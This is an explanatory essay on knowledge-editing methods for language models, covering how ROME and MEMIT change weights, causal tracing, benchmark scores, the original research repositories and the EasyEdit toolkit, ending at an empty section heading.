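# How knowledge-editing methods spread from research code to editing toolkits

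## What knowledge editing is, and how ROME and MEMIT change a model

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model's output about a chosen fact while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the information it uses about the world is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Most editing methods change some of these numbers directly. For example, after a successful edit, a model that used to give Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower gives Rome instead, even when the question is reworded, and its answer about the location of the Louvre stays the same.

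Two methods from 2022 are central to knowledge editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which inserts one fact by changing one weight matrix. Later that year, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once by changing weights across several layers. Both began as research code. Shared libraries, above all EasyEdit (2023), then made them accessible to people who had no part in the research. Tests showed that edits often fail in use or damage the model. How many of these people adopted the methods, and whether they kept using them after those tests, depends a good deal on how the methods work.

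### Why edit the weights at all

A language model's knowledge goes out of date and has gaps. On the MEMIT project page, Meng and colleagues show GPT-3 outputs that name Mike Pence as the current US vice president and place the star Arneb in Aquila, when it is in Lepus. Retraining the model on newer and better text could correct both answers, but it would be too expensive for just two facts.

Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative to retraining from scratch, and it takes less compute. It continues training the finished model on a sentence that states the new fact, but it is hard to control how far the change reaches. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on single false statements, the model also gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects. When they limited how much each weight could change, most neighbouring subjects kept their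 original answers, but the model often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded.

One can also leave the model unchanged and put the new fact into the prompt with each question. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, count such in-context methods as a viable alternative to changing weights. A line in a prompt is easy to remove, but another part of the system has to find the right fact and supply it with every query, and anyone who runs the model without that prompt gets the old answer. Editing therefore seems most useful when the weights will be passed on to others or when someone wants to study them. For a company that answers questions from its own server, a prompt is probably the better choice.

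ROME was mainly meant for studying a model's weights. Meng and colleagues list fixing mistakes among their motives on the project page, but the paper presents ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and adds that "it is not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". The MEMIT paper has more practical aims. Meng and colleagues mention search models that keep up with breaking news, and companies that want a model to know about their own products.

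### Where a transformer recalls a fact

GPT-style models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and a feed-forward network, to each hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, works on each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function transforms the result, and a second matrix projects it back to its original size.

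*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed viewing the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix responds to patterns in the input (the keys) and the second holds what tends to follow each pattern (the values). ROME uses a simpler version of this idea. The second matrix, W, receives a key vector k that represents the subject, and the product Wk is a value vector v that encodes the information the model retrieves about that subject. On this view, the matrix as a whole, rather than any single neuron, stores the fact by mapping one direction to another, and it stores many other facts the same way.

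Meng and colleagues devised a test called causal tracing to find where in the model's layers a fact is recalled. The test runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model has now lost much of the information about which subject the prompt names, and "Paris" becomes less likely.
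3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one saved hidden state back, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If "Paris" recovers, that state carried information that matters for the answer.

Repeating the third run for every token and every layer shows which states matter. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, the probability of the right answer averaged 27.0%, and the noise cut it to about 8.5%, a loss of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states just before the answer recovered much of that loss, as expected. There was also an unexpected second site at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single hidden state (layer 15) recovered 8.7 points on average.

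To test whether attention or the MLPs were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP or attention module did almost nothing. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers process the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in later layers carries this information to the end of the sentence.

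These are averages, and individual facts deviate. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi" rather than the final token, "Electric". The need to restore ten layers at once also seems slightly at odds with ROME's editing only one. To reconcile the two, Meng and colleagues conjecture that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### How ROME writes one fact

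If one matrix in a middle layer maps the key for "Eiffel Tower" to facts about the tower, then changing the matrix's output for that key should change what the model recalls about the tower. ROME makes this change in four steps.

ROME first chooses a layer to edit. For GPT-2 XL this is layer 18, the centre of the causal effect that tracing found for the MLPs. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits carried over to rewordings best at layer 18 and the subject's last token, which they took as confirmation of the tracing result. However, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports better edits at layers chosen by gradient analysis than by causal tracing.

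ROME then computes the key, k*. The model processes a text that ends with the subject, and ROME records the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. This vector depends on the text before the subject, so ROME averages it over short random prefixes that the model generates. The number of prefixes is 50 in the paper's main text and 20 in its appendix. Without prefixes, the overall score on the paper's tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

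The value, v*, is harder to find, because nobody knows in advance which vector represents "is in Rome". ROME finds one by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector and adjusts that vector until the model answers "Rome". A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", because the edit could otherwise stop the model from identifying the Eiffel Tower as a tower. Meng and colleagues call this failure essence drift, and the penalty does not always prevent it. After an edit that made Microsoft the creator of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL sometimes no longer identified it as a game.

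Up to this point no weight has moved. In the last step ROME replaces W with a new matrix W′ that returns v* for k*. Many matrices would do that, and ROME takes the one that fits the old keys and values best, measured by squared error. This has an exact solution:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here ᵀ turns a column into a row, and C is the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, which is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys k. C is large in the directions where keys often point. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 vectors that they collect by running the model on Wikipedia text.

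The formula is a standard least-squares result. Let K be the old keys, V the old values, and C = KKᵀ. The derivation assumes that training left W at the best fit between K and V, so that WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint W′k* = v* with a Lagrange multiplier L gives W′C = VKᵀ + L(k*)ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right gives the update, and substituting the update into the constraint determines L. The assumption about W is made for convenience, since training minimises errors in predicting text, not errors in mapping K to V.

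The edit is called "rank-one" because the change to W is a single column, L, times a single row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. L is what the edit adds to the output, scaled for each input by the row. For any other key k, the output changes by L times the overlap (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. An unrelated fact is therefore left mostly unchanged only if its key has little overlap with the edit, and subjects with similar keys, such as two landmarks in the same city, are the most likely to be affected. The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card for GPT-2 XL.

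### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the average square of the first number in ordinary keys is four times that of the second. The edit should make the key k* = (1, 1) return v* = (2, 1).

C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k* is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The difference between the wanted and current outputs, v* − Wk*, is (1, 0). Dividing this difference by 1.25 gives L = (0.8, 0). The column (0.8, 0) times the row (0.25, 1) is a matrix with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0). Adding it to W gives W′, with rows (1.2, 0.8) and (0, 1).

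To check, W′k* = (1.2 + 0.8, 0 + 1) = (2, 1), as required. The common key (1, 0) now returns (1.2, 0), a shift of 0.2, and the rare key (0, 1) returns (0.8, 1), a shift of 0.8. ROME therefore makes the larger change in the direction that is rare in ordinary text. If we had ignored C and treated both directions alike, each key's output would have shifted by 0.5. Weighting the squared shifts by how common the directions are gives a total disturbance of 0.80 with C and 1.25 without it.

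Suppose a second edit restores the rare key, so that (0, 1) returns (0, 1) again. The same formula gives a matrix with rows (1.2, 0) and (0, 1). But the key from the first edit, (1, 1), now returns (1.2, 1) instead of (2, 1), so most of the first edit is lost. The formula did not protect it because C came from ordinary text and contains no record of that edit. Solving for both edits together would have kept both, but it would have changed the output for the common key (1, 0) by a full unit.

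### How MEMIT writes many facts

Sequential editing applies one edit after another to the same model without restoring it in between, while batch editing inserts many facts in a single update. ROME edits one fact at a time, so it can insert many facts only through sequential editing. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked well up to 10 edits and got worse from 32.

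MEMIT solves for all the new facts together. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the values they should return as the columns of M₁. The gap between wanted and current outputs is R = M₁ − WK₁, and the change to W is:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This matrix minimises the squared error over the old and new keys together. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight λ (a typical value is 15,000) that sets how much the old keys count.

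Gupta and colleagues show that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, preserving old outputs while memorising new ones, but ROME enforces the new outputs exactly, whereas MEMIT balances matching them against preserving the old ones. If C₀ is the matrix C of the two-dimensional example, MEMIT's formula moves the output for (1, 1) to about (1.56, 1), short of the target (2, 1). If C₀ is ten times smaller, the output reaches about (1.93, 1), but the outputs for the old keys change more.

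MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, on the reasoning that many small changes are more robust than one large one. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing identified. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. The difference between that state and the current one is the gap to close. MEMIT edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the gap. Since this edit alters everything downstream, MEMIT runs the model again, measures the remaining gap, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of it. Layer 5 then supplies a quarter of what remains, and the process continues up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. If every edit had exactly its intended effect, each layer would contribute a sixth of the original gap.

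MEMIT's formula can be used without spreading edits across layers, and spreading them doesn't always help. Gupta and colleagues ran MEMIT both ways. For single edits, one layer was enough. For large batches, spreading improved results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but worsened them on Llama-2-7B, a newer model from Meta. The original experiments therefore don't settle whether to spread edits when using MEMIT on a new model.

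Applying batches one after another brings back the weakness of sequential editing. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reports that unrelated behaviour drifts measurably as successive MEMIT updates accumulate.

### How to tell whether an edit worked

Researchers judge an edit by four measures. For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they come to this:

- *Reliability*, or efficacy, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should now continue with "Rome".
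- *Generalization* is how often the new answer appears when someone rewords the prompt, for instance as "Where would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower?"
- *Locality*, or specificity, is how far answers to unrelated prompts stay unchanged. The Louvre should still be in Paris.
- *Portability* is how often the model uses the new fact in reasoning that depends on it. Asked which country the Eiffel Tower stands in, the model should answer Italy.

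*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the field traditionally measured reliability, generalization and locality. Tests of whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it, such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits, came after ROME and MEMIT. Neither the ROME nor the MEMIT paper has a portability score. The closest measure is a consistency score, which measures how closely the model's free text about the subject resembles reference texts that fit the new fact.

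Two datasets supply most of the prompts in these early tests. Levy, Seo and colleagues introduced the older one, zsRE, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) to train systems that extract facts from text by answering questions, and editing researchers later adapted it. In the ROME paper's version, each of 10,000 records holds one true statement to insert, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact, and an answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction. ROME scored 99.8% on the edit prompt and 88.1% on the paraphrase. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after the edit.

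That last figure offers limited reassurance because the model knew only about a quarter of the unrelated facts before the edit. Meng and colleagues also point out that randomly drawn facts are a poor test for damage, which tends to affect related subjects. They built CounterFact partly for this reason. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to which the model should assign a low probability, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours would be other things in Paris.

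CounterFact's main scores are more lenient than zsRE's in one respect, because they compare only two probabilities. If the edited model gives "Rome" 3% and "Paris" 2%, the edit counts as a success even when the model would output something else. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact prompts that pass.

| Model and number of edits | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
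| GPT-2 XL, one at a time | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, one at a time | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, one at a time | Fine-tuning with a cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, one at a time | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 together | No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 together | ROME, sequentially | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 together | MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

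On single edits, ROME is the only method here that does well in all three columns, which helps explain why people got interested in it. After 10,000 sequential edits, it scores about 50% in every column, the same as guessing at random between two answers. MEMIT holds up far better, though a net loss of about one in ten remains among neighbouring prompts that used to pass.

Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and text from models edited with capped fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency score did not show.

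### Three levels of use

People can mean different things when they say that a method like ROME has spread. The most visible use is in research on editing itself, where people run ROME or MEMIT to measure, improve or explain them. This research could flourish even if nobody needed an edited model. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether editing works by comparing both methods with other editors, partly on zsRE. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) studies how to stop edits in different languages from interfering with one another.

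Knowledge editing is used as a tool when somebody wants the edited model for a purpose other than studying the editing method. A researcher might plant a false belief in a model to see whether a lie detector catches it, and a practitioner might correct a wrong answer in a model that runs on their own machine. A fair test is whether they would willingly switch to any other method that gave the same result. The paper that introduced ROME is a borderline case, because Meng and colleagues edited facts largely to test a hypothesis about where GPT stores them.

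Use in a deployed product means that people outside the team get answers from an edited model. This is the most demanding use of a method, because the edits have to hold up when users reword questions, ask follow-ups and ask about other subjects. Showing that a product uses edits also requires the most direct evidence, such as a statement from whoever runs the product that its model contains them. A paper that mentions product updates as a motive isn't enough, and neither is a toolkit download, which could come from a student reproducing a table or an engineer preparing a release.

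## Release records: what the ROME and MEMIT code offered its first users

Anyone who wanted to try ROME in 2022 had to start from its reference implementation, the code released with the paper. The GitHub repository dates from 11 February 2022, the month the paper appeared. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company could legally have put ROME into a product from the start, but most of the repository consisted of tools for running experiments.

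### The ROME repository

The README, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, starts with a one-script installation that uses conda, a tool for managing Python and the graphics card's software. The code runs only on a GPU and supports two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Two notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, demonstrate causal tracing and ROME. A button opens the ROME notebook in Colab, Google's online notebook service, so readers could try an edit in a browser without setting up a machine.

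An edit request has three fields. In the README's example, the prompt is "{} plays the sport of", the subject is "LeBron James" and the new answer is "football". The subject has its own field because ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, so the code must be able to locate that token. Each request edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues explain in the ROME paper that the model stores the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark separately from the statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

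The longest part of the README deals with testing. One folder holds the competing methods, or baselines. A test runner applies any of them to CounterFact and saves a file of results for each case, and a second script summarises the files. The runner also accepts methods from outside, and the README gives four steps for adding a new method, X:

1. Define a class that names X's settings, such as the layer to edit.
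2. Write a file with default values for these settings on GPT-2 XL.
3. Write a function that edits the model and returns it together with the original values of every weight it changed.
4. Add X to the runner's list of methods, which takes one line.

After that, the command that tests ROME also tests X. Only the function in step 3 takes much thought. The repository supplies most of the other things a paper on editing needs, including a dataset, a set of measures and several competing methods, and X's scores can be compared directly with ROME's. That is probably why other researchers built on this code instead of starting over.

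The runner uses the original weights from step 3 to undo each edit before making the next, so every case starts from an unedited model. This is the right design for measuring single edits, but users who wanted to keep a few dozen corrections in one model could not learn from the runner how those corrections would behave together.

### What a practitioner would have missed

Editing any model other than the two supported ones, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, took extra work. ROME needs the matrix C of ordinary keys, which must be computed from the model and layer being edited. The README's source file contains commands for computing C, but only for the two supported models. The developers hid these commands from the displayed page, along with the note "warning this is probably wrong; fixing later."

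There was no maintained package either. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository had no tagged versions in October 2024, so a project that depended on ROME had no numbered release to rely on. The repository had 23 open issues, and the code was last changed on 20 April 2024. Open issues can be questions as well as faults, and two years is a respectable lifespan for research code. Still, a company would want to know who would fix the code when a new version of another library broke it, and the only assurance in the repository was a promise to watch the issue list.

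The documentation remained unfinished. In an August 2026 copy of the README, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the CounterFact section contains only the words "Details coming soon!", though researchers could find a detailed description of CounterFact in the paper. The same copy still lists as planned the methods that will work without HuggingFace, the library that supplies the models. The README also doesn't explain how to save an edited model or run it as a service. This is a small gap, since a programmer could do both with standard tools, but it suggests that the developers were writing mainly for researchers.

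### The MEMIT repository

The MEMIT repository is set up the same way. Its README, *MEMIT*, as reproduced in another user's fork, lists a conda script, one demonstration notebook, a test runner and a script that summarises results. The licence is again MIT, according to Ecosyste.ms' *MEMIT*, a record of a copy uploaded by a different user. An edit request is now a list, and each entry has the same three fields as before. The example makes LeBron James a football player and Michael Jordan a baseball player in one update. The runner has a new option for the number of edits, and the sample command inserts 10,000 facts into GPT-J.

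MEMIT's README is shorter than ROME's. It doesn't list supported models or explain how to add a method, although the runner still tests whatever is in the baselines folder. In the paper, Meng and colleagues edit GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. They report that the GPT-J experiments fit on one workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, that GPT-NeoX needs at least two cards, and that the experiments will not run with less memory. A university laboratory could meet these requirements more easily than a hobbyist with a gaming card.

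Even so, MEMIT was more useful to practitioners with many corrections to make. It could take a whole list of facts, and its test runner measured how they behaved in the same model.

### The results that came with the code

Early users had little evidence beyond the scores in the two papers. The main score is the harmonic mean of reliability, generalization and locality on CounterFact, which is low if any of the three is low. ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL over 7,500 records and 91.5 on GPT-J over 2,000. The best of the other methods, fine-tuning with a cap, scored 66.9 and 68.7. MEND, another of these methods, trains a second network to turn each new fact into a change of weights. When Meng and colleagues trained MEND on CounterFact, its reliability was perfect and its generalization was 97.0%, but its overall score was 14.9 because locality fell to 5.5%.

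ROME's lead was smaller on the older dataset, zsRE, and it fell behind on reworded prompts. A version of MEND trained on zsRE gave the new answer to 99.3% of paraphrases, compared with 88.1% for ROME. The case for ROME therefore rested largely on CounterFact, which the ROME team had designed, with good reason. A user who cared most about reworded prompts and had the resources to train MEND might reasonably have chosen it instead.

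Meng and colleagues' main claim for MEMIT was about scale. They tested 10,000 edits, while earlier work had tested at most 75. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after they inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J, along with the run times they report for 10,000 edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | – |
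| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 29 minutes |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 98 seconds |
| ROME, sequentially | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 12.3 hours |
| MEMIT, one batch | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 7.4 hours |

After sequential ROME edits, the model scored worse than the unedited model on every metric. Plain fine-tuning did much better in this test, but on CounterFact it severely damaged the model's ability to write fluent text. MEMIT's overall CounterFact score was 85.8 on GPT-J and 82.0 on GPT-NeoX, compared with 67.6 for fine-tuning on GPT-J.

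MEMIT needed about 2.7 seconds per fact. Meng and colleagues call their implementation naive because it searches for the target of each fact in turn, when it could search for many at once. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports a similar rate, with 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J taking about nine hours. That would be acceptable for a monthly update. A small batch would be fast enough for breaking news, but many small batches bring back the problems of sequential editing.

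The averages also don't show how results varied by kind of fact. When Meng and colleagues split CounterFact into 27 categories, every method they tested had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays, which is the example in both READMEs. They limit their claims to facts that link a subject to an object by a relation, such as a person to an employer, and did not test spatial, mathematical or procedural knowledge. A successful edit can also lead the model to generate other false statements. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that he invented the first vaccine. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues warn about such guesses and advise against using language models as an authoritative source of facts.

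### Methods built on the two releases

The best-documented descendants of this code are research on editing itself. Some of them change only a few lines of the mathematics.

PMET builds on MEMIT's code and changes two steps. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that the hidden state MEMIT optimises is a poor target for a change to the MLP alone, because it mixes the MLP's output with attention's output and everything from earlier layers. PMET optimises the attention and MLP outputs separately and uses only the MLP's part as the target. It also divides the remaining gap at each layer by the square root of the number of layers left to edit, instead of by the number itself, so the first of six layers accounts for about 41% of the gap instead of 17%.

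The datasets and the rest of the procedure stay the same. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, PMET scored 86.2 overall and MEMIT 85.8. PMET had higher generalization than MEMIT (92.8% against 88.6%) but lower locality (71.4% against 73.7%). The square root seems to matter most, because PMET scored only 83.3 when Li and colleagues went back to MEMIT's even division. Their CounterFact figures for MEMIT and the other baselines on GPT-J match those in the MEMIT paper exactly, including the margins of error, so they probably copied the figures rather than rerunning the methods. Reusing results from a shared benchmark saves many hours of computing, but a lead of 0.4 points between separate experiments is too small to mean much.

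EMMET draws on both releases. Gupta and colleagues start from the standard ROME and MEMIT implementations, add Llama-2-7B to the models, and generalise ROME so that it can insert a batch of facts exactly. In the notation of MEMIT's formula, the change to the weights is:

Δ = R (K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹

For a single fact, this formula is the same as ROME's. In the two-dimensional example, it gives the joint solution that would have kept both edits. The hope was that exact edits would damage the rest of the model less than MEMIT's approximate ones, but the two methods performed almost identically in batches of up to 10,000 edits and harmed the model to a similar degree. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the stronger constraint doesn't make editing more accurate.

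There may be a simpler explanation. The matrix in brackets is hard to invert reliably, because small rounding errors can grow very large, so Gupta and colleagues add 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. The edits are then no longer exact. A standard matrix identity turns the adjusted formula into:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (0.1 C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with a tenth of the weight on the old keys. That would explain why the scores are so close and why EMMET needed a larger weight on the old keys than MEMIT to reach its best result. Exact batch edits might still behave differently from MEMIT's, but this experiment is a weak test of that.

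MEMIT-CSK moves further from the original task, since it corrects common-sense judgments instead of facts about named subjects. The project reuses MEMIT's setup script and adapts its algorithm, according to the repository record, Ecosyste.ms' *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. A common-sense judgment can depend on any word in a sentence, so MEMIT-CSK can edit at the subject, verb or object, and it has its own procedure for choosing layers. Because CounterFact doesn't suit this task, the project adds two other datasets and new measures. One measure, relapse, counts the judgments that were right before the update and wrong after it.

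Other projects adapted the methods without necessarily reusing the code. On the MEMIT project page, Meng and colleagues point to Unified Concept Editing, which adapts ROME and MEMIT to diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a non-transformer language-model architecture. The paper keeps ROME's way of computing keys and values and takes its test cases from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact.

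Researchers also reuse the settings. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* runs MEMIT on GPT-J with the original layers and the original weight on old keys. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) takes PMET's settings for Llama-2-7B from the released code of another method, JEEP, and applies them to Llama 3 and Mistral, citing the models' similar size and structure. Reusing settings saves a lot of work and makes results easier to compare, but a setting that suits one model may suit another poorly.

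Borrowed settings can even replace the "locate" step of a locate-and-edit method. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgments in GPT-2 XL but skips causal tracing because EasyEdit supplies a default layer. The default has some basis, since Meng and colleagues originally traced GPT-2 XL. But they traced facts about subjects, while *CounterMoral* takes its keys from phrases that describe actions, so using the default assumes that the model handles both at the same layer.

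## Toolkit documents: how EasyEdit put many editing methods behind one interface

EasyEdit, the library that supplied *CounterMoral* with its default layer, comes from the natural language processing group at Zhejiang University. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists only that university as an affiliation, but two Tencent research programmes helped fund the work. A survey from the same group, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), lists Ant Group and Alibaba among its affiliations. These ties suggest that companies took an interest in editing, but not that any of them put an edited model into a product.

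Before EasyEdit, each method came with its own code, input format and tests. Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of a standard implementation makes methods hard to compare and "hinders practitioners from applying knowledge editing to applications". So they had practitioners in mind from the start, although in their closing paragraph they mention only further research and new ideas for the NLP community.

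According to the log in EasyEdit's README, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, the developers launched the project on 25 March 2023, released version 0.0.1 on 12 July and posted the paper on 15 August. Wang and colleagues published the paper in the system demonstrations track of ACL 2024, a large conference on language technology.

### How the parts fit together

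EasyEdit splits the work of editing into parts that users can combine:

1. A settings file, one for each pair of method and model, names the model to load and the weights to change.
2. The Editor takes the user's prompts and new answers and converts them into the form that the model needs. A GPT-style model needs prompt and answer joined into one text, while T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing, takes them separately.
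3. The Method makes the edit. Every method has a function called apply_to_model, which takes a request and returns the edited weights.
4. Evaluate tests the model before and after the edit.

EasyEdit has another component, the Trainer, for methods such as MEND that must first train a second network. ROME and MEMIT don't need it.

The shared function makes the methods interchangeable. It closely resembles the function that ROME's developers asked contributors to write, and EasyEdit's developers acknowledge in the README that they reused parts of ROME's code. EasyEdit probably developed from that older convention.

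The library also includes methods that leave the original weights unchanged. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, along with examples of how to use it. SERAC stores edits in a memory and sends matching questions to a smaller second model. GRACE keeps a codebook of replacement hidden states and substitutes one when an input is close to a stored edit.

### One ROME edit from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in Llama-2-7B. The user first loads the settings file for ROME and this model, which selects the second MLP matrix in layer 5. The user then provides the prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the new answer, "Rome", and, optionally, the old answer. As in the original code, ROME also needs the subject, "Eiffel Tower".

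The user can then add test prompts, such as a rewording, a question about the Louvre and a question about the country the tower is in. Finally, the user creates an editor from the settings and calls its edit function. EasyEdit tests the original model, computes the key and value, changes the matrix and tests the model again. It returns the edited model with separate scores for reliability, generalization, locality and portability.

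The main worked examples in the paper and the README use MEND, which doesn't need a subject. Someone who copied one and switched to the ROME settings would also have to supply the subject, so the methods are not quite interchangeable in practice.

The table compares the user's steps with those in the *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* repository.

| Step | ROME repository | EasyEdit, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
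| Install | Run one conda script | Create a conda environment and install a list of packages, or download a Docker image |
| Choose a model | GPT-2 XL or GPT-J | Nine model families |
| Describe the edit | Prompt, subject, new answer | The same, with the old answer optional |
| Measure the result | Run the CounterFact tests | Add test prompts to the edit call |
| Try another method | Select a baseline in the test runner | Load another settings file |
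| Make several edits | The test runner restores the weights after each case | A switch restores the weights or keeps the edits |

EasyEdit saves little work for a single edit to GPT-2 XL, since the original notebook was already simple. It helps more when the user has a newer model or wants to check whether a particular correction worked. The ROME test runner could show that the method did well on thousands of CounterFact records, but a practitioner with one wrong answer to fix cares mostly about that answer and related questions.

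The switch in the last row makes sequential editing easy. In the paper's example it restores the original weights, but in the README's example, which makes three edits, it keeps the edited ones. Three edits are unlikely to cause trouble, but a user could extend the same call to a few hundred, and ROME had already started to get worse at 32 edits on GPT-J.

### Barriers that fell

The biggest change was in the choice of models. A table in the EasyEdit README from April 2024 covers 13 methods and ten model families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Baichuan. ROME and MEMIT work with nine of the ten families, but PMET works with only two, and MELO, which stores edits in small add-on modules, works with only one. When the developers added Llama-3-8B on 24 April 2024, they started with ROME and promised to add the other methods later.

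EasyEdit also supplies default settings that users of the original code would have had to find themselves for a new model. Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing on Llama-2-7B and chose layer 5 for ROME and layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT, so a user can accept these defaults without knowing what causal tracing is.

*EasyEdit*'s developers provided a documentation site for beginners and Colab notebooks for ROME, MEMIT and IKE, each in a GPT-2 and a Llama version. The online demo offers ROME, GRACE and a later method called WISE, but not MEMIT. Visitors can type a prompt and a new answer, choose a method, and test the result on a paraphrase and an unrelated input.

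The group also taught the subject at conferences. In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and Deng (2024) describe a half-day tutorial with 30 minutes on open-source tools. They hoped for more than 100 attendees from industry and universities, although their abstract addresses NLP researchers. The group had given a three-hour tutorial at another conference in 2023. A third, planned for AAAI 2024, did not take place because some speakers could not attend in person.

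In March 2024 the developers added rollback, which removes one unwanted edit and keeps the others. It worked only for GRACE at first, with support for other methods planned. GRACE was the natural place to start because it stores each edit as a separate entry that users can delete. ROME adds every edit to the same matrix and computes each one with the earlier edits in place, so subtracting an old edit might stop later ones from giving the intended answers. Even for GRACE, rollback identifies an edit by its new answer unless the user chooses another label, so it could confuse two edits that share an answer.

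The developers promised long-term maintenance, including bug fixes and responses to new requests, which is perhaps what matters most to a company. The log lists frequent updates up to April 2024, many of them about the group's own research, such as papers on making a model less toxic and on editing its concepts or its answers about images. Wang and colleagues also thank Tom Hartvigsen, who developed GRACE, for work on its implementation, and the teams behind MELO and PMET for their support. Researchers could get others to compare against their method by getting it into EasyEdit.

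### What users still needed

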